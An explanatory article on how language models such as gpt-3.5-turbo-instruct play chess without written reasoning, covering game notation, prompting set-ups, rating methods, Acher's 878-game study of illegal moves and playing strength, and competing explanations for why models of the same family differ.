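# Chess and board-game play by general-purpose language models answering without reasoning

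## How a language model plays a board game without reasoning first

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build general-purpose language models to write, answer questions and produce program code, not to play board games. The models can still play because their training text includes written records of games. When a model is given the opening moves of a chess game, the most likely continuation is another chess move. Many models play badly this way, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, plays about as well as a club player without writing any analysis before its move.

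A conventional chess program chooses a move by trying out continuations, looking at a move, the opponent's reply, and the move after that. Researchers want to know whether a language model does anything similar inside its network when it has to answer at once. The question matters because some methods for overseeing AI systems depend on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If a model could plan several steps ahead without writing anything, those methods would miss part of its planning.

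### From game record to move

Chess software mostly stores games in PGN, Portable Game Notation. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which Steven J. Edwards coordinated for the readers of an internet newsgroup, divides a record into a header and a list of moves. The header consists of labelled entries in square brackets for the players, the event, the result and so on. Here is a record that breaks off after three plies (a ply is one move by one player, so a full numbered move is two plies):

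```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]
[WhiteElo "2100"]
[BlackElo "2050"]

1. e4 c5 2. Nf3
```

A letter names the piece (K, Q, R, B, and N for the knight), and a letter and number name the square where it lands. Pawns get no letter, so "e4" is a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "#" checkmate. Castling is "O-O" on the king's side and "O-O-O" on the queen's side. Some experiments use a plainer format that gives only the starting and finishing squares, so the knight move above becomes "g1f3".

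The other common way to put chess into text is FEN, Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which describes a single position in one line. The position at the end of the record above is:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The first block lists the board row by row, starting from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest records that it is Black's turn, both players may still castle on either side, no en passant capture is available, one ply has passed since the last pawn move or capture, and the game is at move two.

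A FEN line states where every piece stands, whereas a model given a PGN record has to work out the current position from the moves, a task researchers call state tracking. A model has probably seen far more PGN, though, because games usually appear in that format in collections and on websites.

A small program connects the model to the board. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes one that let gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play strangers on the chess site Lichess. At each turn, the program sends the model the header and every move so far, ending where the next move belongs. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a unit of text that is often a fragment of a word. The program takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until it has a whole move. It then plays the move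 on the board, waits for the opponent to move, and sends the model the updated record. Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and gave them ratings of 2900 and 2800. Carlini thought the ratings made little difference but did not test this.

Small details of the prompt's text can greatly affect how well a model plays. In *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, Cook reports another writer's observation that openly available models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space, probably because a model's vocabulary attaches spaces to the front of words, so a space at the end creates an unfamiliar sequence. Leaving the space out can also cause errors. In one of Carlini's games, the human opponent castled kingside, the record ended in "O-O", and the model continued it with "-O", which changed the opponent's move to queenside castling. This error,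 the closest Carlini's set-up had come to an illegal move, was the fault of the program around the model.

A completion model continues the text it is given, so it can be prompted with a bare game record. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, are completion models. So is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, although OpenAI also trained it to follow instructions. A chat model has had further training to answer messages in a conversation, and it receives the game inside a message, usually with a request to reply with only a move. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 50 models, identifies reasoning models by their separate space for thinking before the reply.

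The labels "chat model" and "reasoning model" describe how a model was built, not whether it reasoned before a given move. An ordinary chat model may write a paragraph about the position before choosing a move, and some reasoning models have a setting that turns off the chain of thought.

### What "immediate" permits

An immediate answer is a move the model gives without first writing out any reasoning, either as visible analysis or in a hidden chain of thought, and without calling a chess engine. The network can still do any computation it is capable of while producing the move.

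A forward pass is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction of the next token. A chess move usually takes a few tokens, so an immediate answer involves a few forward passes. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation can build on one another. Written reasoning lifts that limit because every token the model writes becomes input to a further pass. Without written reasoning, the model has the same number of layers to find a forced mate in five as to find an obvious recapture.

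The passes that produce the move can use internal values the network computed at every earlier token of the game record. Most systems store these values between steps, though recomputing them would give the same answer more slowly. By move 30 the record is a couple of hundred tokens or more, and the values computed over it include information about where the pieces stand and perhaps which of them are under attack. Requiring an "immediate" answer is therefore less strict than requiring a single forward pass, and much less strict than requiring no computation.

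In models of the usual design, the values computed at a token depend only on the text up to and including that token. This limits lookahead, which here means choosing a move by representing later moves and their consequences. What the network computes at White's twentieth move can't depend on Black's actual reply, though it might prepare for likely replies. The network has to do any analysis that depends on the opponent's latest move at the tokens that spell out that move, the tokens of any instructions after it, and the few tokens of the answer.

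### Recall, judgement and lookahead

A model that immediately answers with an excellent move could have found it in at least three ways. Each has a counterpart in Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), which laid out how a computer might play the game.

One possible mechanism is recall. Shannon dismissed the idea of a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every possible position, because there are roughly 10<sup>43</sup> positions. The idea is practical for opening moves, however, and Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings. Recall is enough to explain why a language model answers 1. e4 with e5, since that reply appears countless times in its training data. But recall of whole games stops helping soon after the opening. Carlini played a few dozen games against the OpenAI model, reports reaching positions that had never occurred online, and found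 that it still played remarkably well.

It is harder to rule out that the model is recalling fragments of games. Shannon pointed out that a master knows hundreds or thousands of standard situations, such as the knight sacrifice on f7, and is guided by a position's resemblance to one of them. Anything that has learned enough of these fragments, and can tell when each applies, is doing more than recalling in the ordinary sense.

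A language model that plays without reasoning relies on learned judgement. Shannon wrote a formula for judging a chess position without playing it on. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1; each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point; each available move adds a tenth. The simplest program using this formula scores the position after each of its legal moves and picks the move with the highest score. A network could learn a much richer scoring rule, or it could learn directly which moves strong players tend to make in each kind of position. The second approach can work well because the players in the training games did calculate, often for many minutes, and the network can learn the results without repeating the calculation.

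A language model playing this way predicts likely moves, which are usually but not always good. When Carlini gave the model the start of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two, the model replied by bringing out its own king. That reply is terrible, but it is common among people who play the Bongcloud, because they are seldom trying to win.

The third possibility is lookahead. In Shannon's account, a machine lists its own moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the machine. In his diagram, which has three moves with three replies each, the worst outcomes of the moves are +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the first. Lookahead is needed because a scoring formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen takes Black's queen, White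 is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures on the next move.

A strong move alone doesn't show whether it came from keeping track of the board, evaluating the position or calculating ahead. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) treat these as separate abilities in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a classification of 84 lines of recent chess research, and they don't count good moves alone as evidence of calculation. Legal moves raise a smaller version of the same problem. Carlini argues that a model has to think at least one move ahead to avoid leaving its king open to capture, and Shannon's program did check legality that way, by making each move and checking whether the king could be captured. But a network could also learn to recognise a pinned piece on sight, without considering the next move.

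If a language model looks ahead at all when it answers immediately, it must follow a few lines of play and ignore the rest. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn, which makes 1,225 lines of play after two plies, 42,875 after three and about 1.5 million after four, or two moves by each side. A large language model carries roughly ten thousand numbers forward at each token, too few to hold 1.5 million separate boards.

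Every good player searches selectively, so selectivity is not disqualifying. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud over a position, examined 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Fast engines are selective too. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average when it searches to a depth of 50 plies, according to the project's FAQ. At that rate, a four-ply search would cover about five lines.

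Selective lookahead uses judgement to choose which moves to follow, so evidence that a model has learned judgement isn't evidence against lookahead. A model could well use both, and researchers have found signs of narrow lookahead inside networks trained only on chess. The hard part of testing a general-purpose model for lookahead is finding positions where judgement alone would pick the wrong move.

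### Measures of play

The usual summary of playing strength is an Elo rating, a number from which one can work out how two players should score against each other. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. For a player with rating *R* against an opponent with rating *R*<sub>opp</sub>, the expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

A player rated 1500 should score about 24 points in 100 games against a player rated 1700. The rating difference is 200, so the expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 0.24.

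Researchers rate a language model by solving the formula for the model's rating, *R*. Kolasani and colleagues hold the engine's rating fixed at each strength setting and find the *R* at which the expected points equal the points the model scored. A model that scores 24% against a 1700-rated engine gets a rating of 1500. Their method also gives a margin of error, which is wide when there are few games. For 30 games at that score, it is about 145 points in either direction. If the model wins or loses every game, no finite rating fits.

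The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to the rating of every player in a group changes none of the predictions, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the group that produced it. This causes confusion in discussions of chess by language models, which often list ratings from unrelated scales together. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* explains that the international chess federation FIDE uses Elo, Chess.com uses Glicko-1, and Lichess uses Glicko-2. Their players also differ, and Lichess ratings are often higher, so the site advises against direct comparison.

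Engine settings are only loosely tied to rating scales. The Dragon engine that Kolasani and colleagues used starts at roughly 250 on the Chess.com scale and gains 125 points with each level. Stockfish can be limited to a chosen Elo. In a 2019 note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), a developer ties that setting to one small engine rated about 2000 on a list of computer programs, and concedes that the tie to the list is "a bit weak". A tournament in which language models play only one another has no link to human ratings unless the organisers add an outside opponent. The weakest opponent in some studies picks legal moves at random. Shannon played against such an opponent and could generally checkmate it in four or five moves.

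Collecting evidence from whole games is slow, since a single blunder can decide a game after thirty sound moves. Researchers therefore also grade individual moves using the chess engine Stockfish at full strength. The engine scores the position before and after each move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Kolasani and colleagues use a Lichess formula to convert those scores into an estimated chance of winning, and count a drop of 10 percentage points as an inaccuracy, 20 as a mistake and 30 as a blunder. Losing three pawns' worth of material from a level position lowers the estimate from 50% to about 25%, which is a mistake. The same loss by a player who was six pawns ahead lowers it from about 90% to 75%, which is only an inaccuracy. Average error rates therefore depend partly on how lopsided the games were.

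The legal-move rate is the share of a model's proposed moves that the rules allow. Even a model with a high rate can make an illegal move in many of its games, because a game takes many moves. Shannon put a typical chess game at about 40 moves by each side. If each of a model's moves has a 0.99 chance of being legal, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 40 are legal is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.67, so the model makes an illegal move in about one game in three. The share of games without an illegal move from the model falls to about 13% at 0.95 per move and rises to about 96% at 0.999.

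The formula treats illegal moves as independent, which is convenient but not strictly true. If a model's illegal moves cluster in a few unusual games, more of the other games finish without one than the formula predicts. The rules of the experiment matter at least as much. Some experiments count the first illegal move as a forfeit. Kolasani and colleagues allow three attempts at each step and let the model ask for a list of the legal moves, so a model can propose illegal moves all through a game and still complete it.

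## Full chess games by completion models

On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported on X that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at about 1800 Elo. According to Carlini, OpenAI had released the model that same day. Slatton had earlier found that GPT-4, a chat model, played poorly, even though it received descriptions of the board and could reason in writing before it moved. He had hoped for a rating of about 1000, but GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that searched one ply deep. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had reported a better result, rating ChatGPT at about 1000 with the right prompt, though the post was later marked as out of date.

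For the new model, Slatton left out the descriptions and the reasoning. The prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster's game, and Slatton entered Stockfish's moves by hand. The model easily beat Stockfish at level 4, which Slatton estimated at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, estimated at 2000. It never tried an illegal move. The figure of 1800 was therefore a guess between those two ratings, based on a few games. It matched what Boris Power of OpenAI had said about GPT-4, a claim for which the company had published no evidence.

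Slatton also noticed that in the lost games, after the model blundered, it could still predict the move with which Stockfish punished the blunder. A player who checked the opponent's best reply before moving would have used that knowledge to avoid the blunder. Slatton concluded that adding "a tiny bit of search" from outside would probably lift the model above 2000. The thread doesn't include a count of how often this happened, and people who do look ahead also blunder and notice a second too late. Still, a player relying on judgement alone would be expected to lose this way.

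*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (Karvonen, 2024) also puts the model at 1800. Karvonen automated the games in September 2023, and Slatton's thread reproduces the results. The model played 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. Of its roughly 8,000 moves, 99.7% were legal, and the longest game lasted 147 moves. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that many of GPT-4's losses came from its own illegal moves, so those 30 games are a poor guide to which model chose better moves.

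### Acher's 878 games

These reports used different prompts and opponents, and often very few games. In *Debunking the Chessboard* (30 September 2023), Acher tried to replicate them on a budget of $100. The study covers four OpenAI models and 878 games. A game stopped as soon as the model produced output that the program could not play as a legal move.

| Model | Type | Opponent | Games | Stopped by an illegal output |
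|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | Stockfish | 439 | 70 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | Stockfish, after random opening moves | 73 | 2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | random mover | 61 | 16 |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | Stockfish or random mover | 73 | 72 |
| gpt-4 | chat | Stockfish | 94 | 30 |
| gpt-4 | chat | random mover | 85 | 26 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | Stockfish | 30 | 28 |
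| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | random mover | 23 | 17 |

The completion models received a PGN header followed by the moves so far. The header described an imaginary world championship game between Magnus Carlsen (rated 2885) and Ian Nepomniachtchi (rated 2812) and gave the result as a win for White. The chat models received the moves as messages, with an instruction to play as a top grandmaster. Acher capped each answer at five or six tokens, so the models could give a move but no analysis.

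Stockfish played at several reduced skill settings, which Acher estimated at ratings between 1300 and 2000. The engine varies its moves at these settings, and Acher found that the games differed enough without a need to force different openings. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played White in 401 of its 573 games and Black in the other 172.

### The 70 illegal outputs

The 70 stopped games are 16% of the 439 that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played against Stockfish from the normal starting position. Most of the outputs that Acher lists for these games weren't moves, so the stopped games aren't good evidence of a poor grasp of the rules.

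In 49 games the model output "1-0", and in four it output "1-". PGN uses "1-0" to record a win for White. The model had Black in all but one of the "1-0" games, so the output amounts to a resignation. In the exception, the model had White and output a win for itself instead of a move. Acher ran 48 of the positions through Stockfish. White had a forced mate in 19 and a clear advantage in 25, so resigning was premature in the other four. A text predictor could be expected to resign like this, because the header already recorded a White win and strong players usually resign well before mate. The record of a real game would often have stopped at about the same point.

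Six more outputs were pawn promotions that broke off after the equals sign, such as "exf8=" with no letter for the new piece. Acher found that raising the token limit, the most obvious possible cause, didn't help much. Another five outputs began with a curly bracket, which opens a comment in PGN. One of these continued with a clock time and another with the name of Leko, a grandmaster.

That leaves six ordinary moves that the rules forbid: Kb3, Nxa3, bxc3, Qa7, f7 and Rxh5. The model made about 23,066 moves in these games, so the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error:

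| What counts as illegal | Outputs | Share of 439 games | Share of moves | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unplayable output | 70 | 15.9% | 0.30% | 330 moves |
| All except "1-0" | 21 | 4.8% | 0.091% | 1,100 moves |
| All except "1-0" and "1-" | 17 | 3.9% | 0.074% | 1,360 moves |
| Only ordinary moves | 6 | 1.4% | 0.026% | 3,840 moves |

Someone playing against the model has to deal with all 70. The bottom row is the better measure of state tracking, because a resignation or a stray comment doesn't show that the model has lost track of the pieces. At the rate in that row, about 99 in 100 games of 40 moves would contain no illegal move.

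Acher sorted eight illegal moves by cause, apparently these six and two from the games with random openings. In three, the model moved a pinned piece, exposing its own king. In another three, a piece moved through another piece. In one, a pawn captured a pawn of its own colour, and in the last, around move 174 of a very long game, a piece moved to a square it could not reach. The model made only three pin errors in more than 500 games, so it could handle pins, whether by looking a move ahead or by recognising them on sight.

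The older completion model text-davinci-003 did far worse when Acher gave it the same kind of prompt. It made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, including all 21 against an opponent that moved at random. Its games lasted 12 moves on average, and the only one it finished was a loss in 16 moves to a weak Stockfish setting. The illegal moves looked like proper chess moves but were impossible on the board. Roughly one in every 12 moves was illegal, about 300 times the rate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Prompting with a bare game record is therefore not enough to make a completion model play chess.

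The chat models ranked between the completion models or below them. Against Stockfish, gpt-4 lasted 48 moves on average, but 30 of its 94 games ended in an illegal output. At least 28 of those outputs were ordinary moves, about 0.6% of the 4,527 it played, and 11 of the 28 were king moves. Acher's program completed promotions automatically for gpt-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Even with this help, gpt-4 scored only 4.5 points. Acher's rating for it, 1305 with illegal outputs counted as losses, is very rough because it is based on so few points. The older chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, finished two of its 30 games and lost both.

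### Strange opponents and strange openings

A model that relied on memorised games should have trouble against an opponent that plays nonsensical moves. Acher first tested this with the random mover. In the 61 games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made no forbidden moves. Thirteen games stopped at a cut-off promotion and three at a comment. Of the other 45, the model won 44, in about 14 moves on average, and drew one by repetition. The stopped games make up 26% of the total, a higher share than against Stockfish, because a player who is easily beating a random mover promotes more pawns.

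In the second test, each game began with random moves, usually ten, before the model and Stockfish took over. Acher was following up a claim on X that such openings made GPT models play much worse. The claim's backers deleted it after further experiments, some done with Acher, did not support it. Two of the 73 games (2.7%) stopped because the model played a forbidden move, Qxc6+ in one and Bc5 in the other. The rate in normal games was 1.4%, but with only two cases the difference could easily be chance.

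Almost no recorded game can have begun with the same ten random moves, so the model could not have been following a stored game and had to work out where the pieces stood. Acher did not calculate a rating for these games because the random moves quickly gave one side a large advantage. A player in Slatton's thread also disrupted a game, by giving away pieces on purpose, and the model made only legal moves to the end. In that player's previous game, a normal one, it had made an illegal move late in the middlegame.

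### How strong was it?

Acher calculated the rating with the method that FIDE uses for tournament performances, which adds a correction for the player's percentage score to the average rating of the opponents:

$$R_{\text{performance}} = \overline{R}_{\text{opp}} + d(p)$$

Here *p* is the share of available points the player scored, and *d*(*p*) is a value from a FIDE table that is zero at 50% and negative below that. The model scored 142 points against Stockfish. That is 38.5% of the points available in the 369 games without an illegal output, which gives a rating of 1743. If the 70 games stopped for an illegal output count as losses, the score falls to 32.3% and the rating to 1696. Both results imply an average opponent rating of about 1825.

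Excluding the stopped games inflates the model's rating, because it was losing most of them. The effect is clearest in Acher's separate ratings for each colour. Without the stopped games, the model rates 1809 as Black and 1725 as White, which is odd because White has the advantage of moving first. When they count as losses, it rates 1671 as Black and 1715 as White. Nearly all the resignations came when the model played Black, so excluding them removes dozens of its losses as Black. The lower ratings are fairer, except that they also count as losses the few games in which the model had a good position but a promotion or comment ended the game.

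Temperature made more difference than colour. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, and at 0.8 it often draws a less likely one. Across all games, the model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. One plausible reason is that choosing the most likely move each turn avoids the occasional errors any single player makes, while random sampling reintroduces some of them.

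Temperature seems to have had more than the slight effect on illegal outputs that Acher describes. About 101 of the 439 games used the higher setting, and 29 of those (29%) stopped on an illegal output, compared with 41 of 338 (12%) at temperature 0. The two groups may have differed in colours and opponents, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance alone.

The famous names in the header seem to have mattered little. Acher ran 99 games with an altered header that listed a tournament in Rennes and the scrambled names "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2737 and 2612. The model's rating in these games was 1752, compared with 1742 across all games at temperature 0. The altered header still described two very strong players, so this test did not cover how the model plays when the header suggests weak ones.

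In a later experiment in Acher's published code, the prompt strongly influenced whether the models played g6 or Nf6 after 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Qh5. White threatens checkmate by capturing on f7. The reply g6 stops this, while Nf6 attacks the queen but allows mate on the next move, a common mistake in beginners' games. A player who always looked one ply ahead and wanted to win would play g6 or another defence under any prompt. A model that predicts what the players in a given game record would do would not necessarily do so. This doesn't rule out lookahead, since a model could detect the mate and still imitate a player who misses it. But whether such a model plays a good move depends partly on the kind of game the prompt suggests.

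Acher estimated a rating of 1750, give or take 50, for play at temperature 0. Acher chose that margin by judgement rather than calculating it. Chance alone, over 439 independent games, would account for about 35 points in either direction. The opponents' ratings are a larger source of uncertainty, because Acher took them from estimates made for a particular version of Stockfish and warned readers to treat them with caution.

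Karvonen examined how inaccurate such estimates can be. The weakest setting of Stockfish 16 has an official rating of 1320, from tests that Karvonen says allowed 120 seconds per move. That is too slow for language-model experiments, so Karvonen's benchmarks gave the engine 0.1 seconds. The shorter time made little difference at the weakest setting, where the engine scored 45% against a copy of itself that had a hundred times as long per move.

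The short time limit did matter at higher settings. Level 15 should be about 300 points stronger than level 9, but karvonenadam reported in a comment that it scored only 65.5% against level 9 at a hundredth of a second per move, which corresponds to a gap of about 110 points. A model's rating can therefore be too high if it comes from beating a high setting under this time limit. Acher limited Stockfish by search depth instead of time, which avoids this distortion but doesn't guarantee that the settings kept their official strength.

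The model's standing among human players is also uncertain. Acher first thought that a rating of 1750 would put it in the top 30% of blitz players on Lichess. After a reader pointed out that Lichess and FIDE ratings differ, Acher revised the estimate to the top 15%, assuming that 1750 was comparable with a FIDE rating.

A more recent table suggests that assumption was generous. In November 2026, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gave the model a rating of 1643 after 118 games, with a 95% interval from 1545 to 1741. Chessbenchllm anchors its ratings to the Lichess scale using programs that have played thousands of games on Lichess. The program rated closest to the model is maia-1100, a neural network trained to play like a human of modest strength, at 1628. Chessbenchllm converts a rating of 1740 to about 1468 on the FIDE scale, so 1643 would convert to a lower FIDE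 rating, some 300 points below Acher's estimate.

The two results may not be directly comparable, because the prompts may have differed. chessbenchllm normally sends a model the FEN line, a drawing of the board and the move history, asks for a move as a starting and a finishing square, and allows one retry after an illegal move. It describes no separate prompt for completion models. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received this prompt, its input was less like the plain game records with which it had played well in 2023. Its moves were still legal on the first attempt 99.6% of the time.

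Its results on the site also include 39 draws in 118 games, a high share for this level. In ten games against the random mover on 22 April 2026, chessbenchllm records eight wins and two draws, both because the same position had occurred five times. A random mover would rarely go back and forth for so long unless it had few legal moves left, so the model was probably far ahead. A player who was trying to win and looked even one ply ahead would have avoided the repetition. A text predictor may instead continue a pattern that already appears several times in the game record.

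On the same day, the model drew three games as White against maia-1900, a stronger network of the same kind, and chessbenchllm lists all three as ending by fivefold repetition after 45 moves. If these were one game played three times, the 118 games contain less information than 118 different games would, and the interval around 1643 should be wider.

### A result that is hard to repeat

Outside researchers can probably no longer test gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in September 2025 that it would shut the model down on 28 September 2026. By November 2026 the model was no longer on the list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI explains there that a model past its shutdown date is no longer available through the standard interface, though the company sometimes arranges dedicated access. Microsoft, which also offered the model through Azure, had listed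 a retirement date of 11 November 2025.

OpenAI has also shut down the other three models in Acher's study. Its shutdown date was 4 January 2024 for text-davinci-003 and 23 October 2026 for gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI never released the weights of any of the four models, so nobody outside the company can run them or examine their internals for signs of lookahead. Acher published the games, the settings and the exchanges with each model, so others can still check the counts and study the moves.

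Among models that answer without reasoning, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still ranks first in the chessbenchllm table. GPT-5.2, released more than two years later, scores 645 with thinking switched off. Reasoning models now hold the top places overall, led by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243.

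## Why models from the same family play so differently

In Acher's games, OpenAI's completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played like a club player, while the chat models gpt-3.5-turbo and the newer gpt-4 did far worse. OpenAI has published little about how it trained these models, so outsiders have had to infer the reason from the games. The reason matters for judging lookahead. A chat model may play badly because it never learned chess, or because it learned chess but doesn't use the skill in a conversation. In the second case, its bad moves are poor evidence of what its network can compute.

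### One winner among thirteen models

In November 2024 a blogger known as dynomight extended the comparison to other companies' models in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Rauno counts 13 models, each of which played Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. Some came from OpenAI, and the rest were open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), every model received the same prompt, which told it that it was a chess grandmaster and asked for the next move in standard notation.

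Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat the engine. The small open model llama-3.2-3b lost all 50 of its games (Dataconomy, 2024), and two versions of the much larger llama-3.1-70b did only slightly better. Qwen-2.5-72b and command-r-v01 also failed. O1-mini played poorly too, but it is a reasoning model, so its moves weren't immediate answers.

Stockfish gives pieces away at its lowest setting, so a model that keeps losing to it is playing very badly. But beating it can't confirm Acher's estimate of 1750 Elo for the winning model, because the opponent was too weak to test a player of that strength.

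Illegal moves did not end these games. For the open models, Dynomight generated the legal moves in each position and applied a grammar, which blocks any token that could not be part of one of those moves. OpenAI's interface didn't fully support grammars, so OpenAI's models had up to ten attempts at a legal move. If all of them failed, the program picked a legal move at random.

A reader of the Hackaday article objected that frequent illegal moves are the main weakness of language models at chess, so a test that removes them isn't a fair measure of strength. This is a sound objection if the aim is to rate the models. But limiting the models to legal moves also makes their failures more informative, because the open models still lost. It does hide how often each model lost track of the board.

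The filter may have made the open models look slightly worse than they were, because it works one token at a time. If a model is about to write "Nxd5" when no knight can capture on d5, but some other knight move is legal, the filter allows the "N" and then forces the model to finish with a legal knight move. The model might have moved a bishop instead if it could have started the move over.

The same reader suspected that the order of the legal moves leaked Stockfish's ranking. If the program took the moves from Stockfish's analysis, they would be listed from best to worst, and a model that favoured the top of the list would seem to play well. But a grammar blocks tokens without showing the model a list, so the order should make no difference. The winner was also an OpenAI model, and the OpenAI models played without the grammar.

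The OpenAI models also ran at the company's default temperature, while the open models ran at 0.7 and in a compressed form that stores each weight less precisely. Both choices could have weakened the open models, but probably not enough to explain the result. In Acher's games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct still rated about 1500 at a temperature of 0.8.

Rauno lists the four explanations that Dynomight proposed. Large base models may play chess well until training for conversation destroys the skill. The winner may have trained on more chess games. Some network architectures may suit chess better than others. Or different kinds of training data may compete, so a model learns chess well only if chess makes up enough of the data. Many readers preferred a fifth explanation, that the winner was not really playing.

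### A hidden chess engine

One commenter on dynomight's page offered to bet money that OpenAI had cheated by letting the model call a chess engine. In crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, scott_w suspected that the model had learned to recognise a chess game and hand it to an engine. In the same thread, swiftcoder thought that OpenAI had singled out chess as a benchmark worth winning, then dropped the special treatment in later models once the publicity faded. A third user linked to a code change that had added chess tests.

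The code change shows that somebody wanted to measure chess ability. It isn't evidence of a chess engine, because a company that wanted a better score could train its model on more games instead.

The model's mistakes are a stronger argument against the theory that a chess engine chooses its moves. A conventional engine plays only legal moves, even at its weakest setting, but in Acher's games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct occasionally played illegal moves or wrote something that wasn't a move at all. Its rating also fell at the higher temperature, a setting that has no obvious effect on an engine's choice of move. It also answered a joke opening with a joke move, which an engine trying to win would not do.

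Text predictors can play chess without an engine, and much smaller networks have learned to play respectably from game records alone. OpenAI could in principle have disguised an engine by adding errors of this kind, but doing so would have been elaborate and unnecessary.

### Chess in the training data

The best evidence about OpenAI's data comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on whether a strong model can learn a task well from a weaker model's flawed answers. One of the tasks is solving chess puzzles. The weaker models trained on 50,000 puzzles, then labelled another 50,000 for the stronger models to learn from.

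For GPT-4's pretraining, its initial training on text, OpenAI included chess games in PGN, but only those whose players had an Elo rating of 1800 or higher (appendix, section A.2).

This shows that someone at OpenAI selected chess games by quality rather than just taking whatever games appeared in text from the web. Willison (2024) thinks this selection explains why no other company's models had shown any skill at chess by then. The appendix passage doesn't give the number of games. A commenter on Rauno's post guessed that chess games made up between 1% and 4% of the documents in OpenAI's training data, and a smaller share of the tokens, since game records are short.

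The passage is about GPT-4 and doesn't mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight, who learned of the paper from the writer Gwern, called it the closest thing available to a source for the common belief that the GPT-3.5 model had trained on millions of games. Because that model plays so well, others have guessed that its training data included a similar collection. The guess is reasonable, but since it is based on the model's skill, it can't also be evidence that the data caused the skill.

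Acher's results offer some indirect support. The older completion model text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in almost every game, even with the same kind of prompt. OpenAI must have changed something between that model and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A new collection of chess games would be a simple explanation, but the company could have changed many other parts of the training.

Training data doesn't fully explain the differences, because GPT-4 had trained on strong players' games and its chat version still did badly in Acher's games. Good data may still be necessary for good play, and it could explain why OpenAI's models had an advantage over open ones.

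It is probably a coincidence that the 1800 threshold matches the early estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating. The threshold was a minimum, so the average player in the collection was stronger than 1800, and the two ratings may not be on the same scale.

A filter like this could also do harm. A reader of dynomight's article pointed to a route-planning model that was trained only on expert drivers' routes and invented roads when it met a closure. A chess model trained only on good games might likewise go wrong after bad moves. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct coped well with random opponents and random openings, so if its data was filtered this way, the filter did not cause this weakness.

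*Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* (2025) tests the effect of data more directly by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further, on positions in FEN paired with good moves. The resulting model, ChessLLM, reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish when it could sample ten times. Training on data from long games produced a rating 350 points higher than training on short ones.

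ChessLLM had an easier task than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because FEN removes the need to track the board state and ten samples allow more chances than one. Even so, the 350-point difference shows how much the choice of chess data can matter. It also suggests that a model may need examples from late in the game, which are scarce in a collection of short games.

### Architecture and competition between data

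Architecture can't easily explain the differences within a family. OpenAI has not published the designs, but the names suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are versions of one model with different later training. Architecture could still explain why the open models did worse than OpenAI's.

Dynomight had cited several strong chess networks as evidence that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can play well. A reader pointed out that these networks classified a position by its best move, or labelled the squares that a piece should leave and enter, rather than predicting text. Dynomight conceded the mistake and cited Karvonen's small language model instead. That model is better evidence because it is an ordinary text-predicting transformer that learned chess from game records. If the large open models failed, the transformer design is therefore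 unlikely to be the reason.

A network has a fixed number of weights for everything it learns, so different subjects in its training data may compete for them. If chess is a tiny part of the training text, improving at chess reduces the overall prediction error very little, and training may favour other subjects. A small network trained only on chess can use all its weights for chess.

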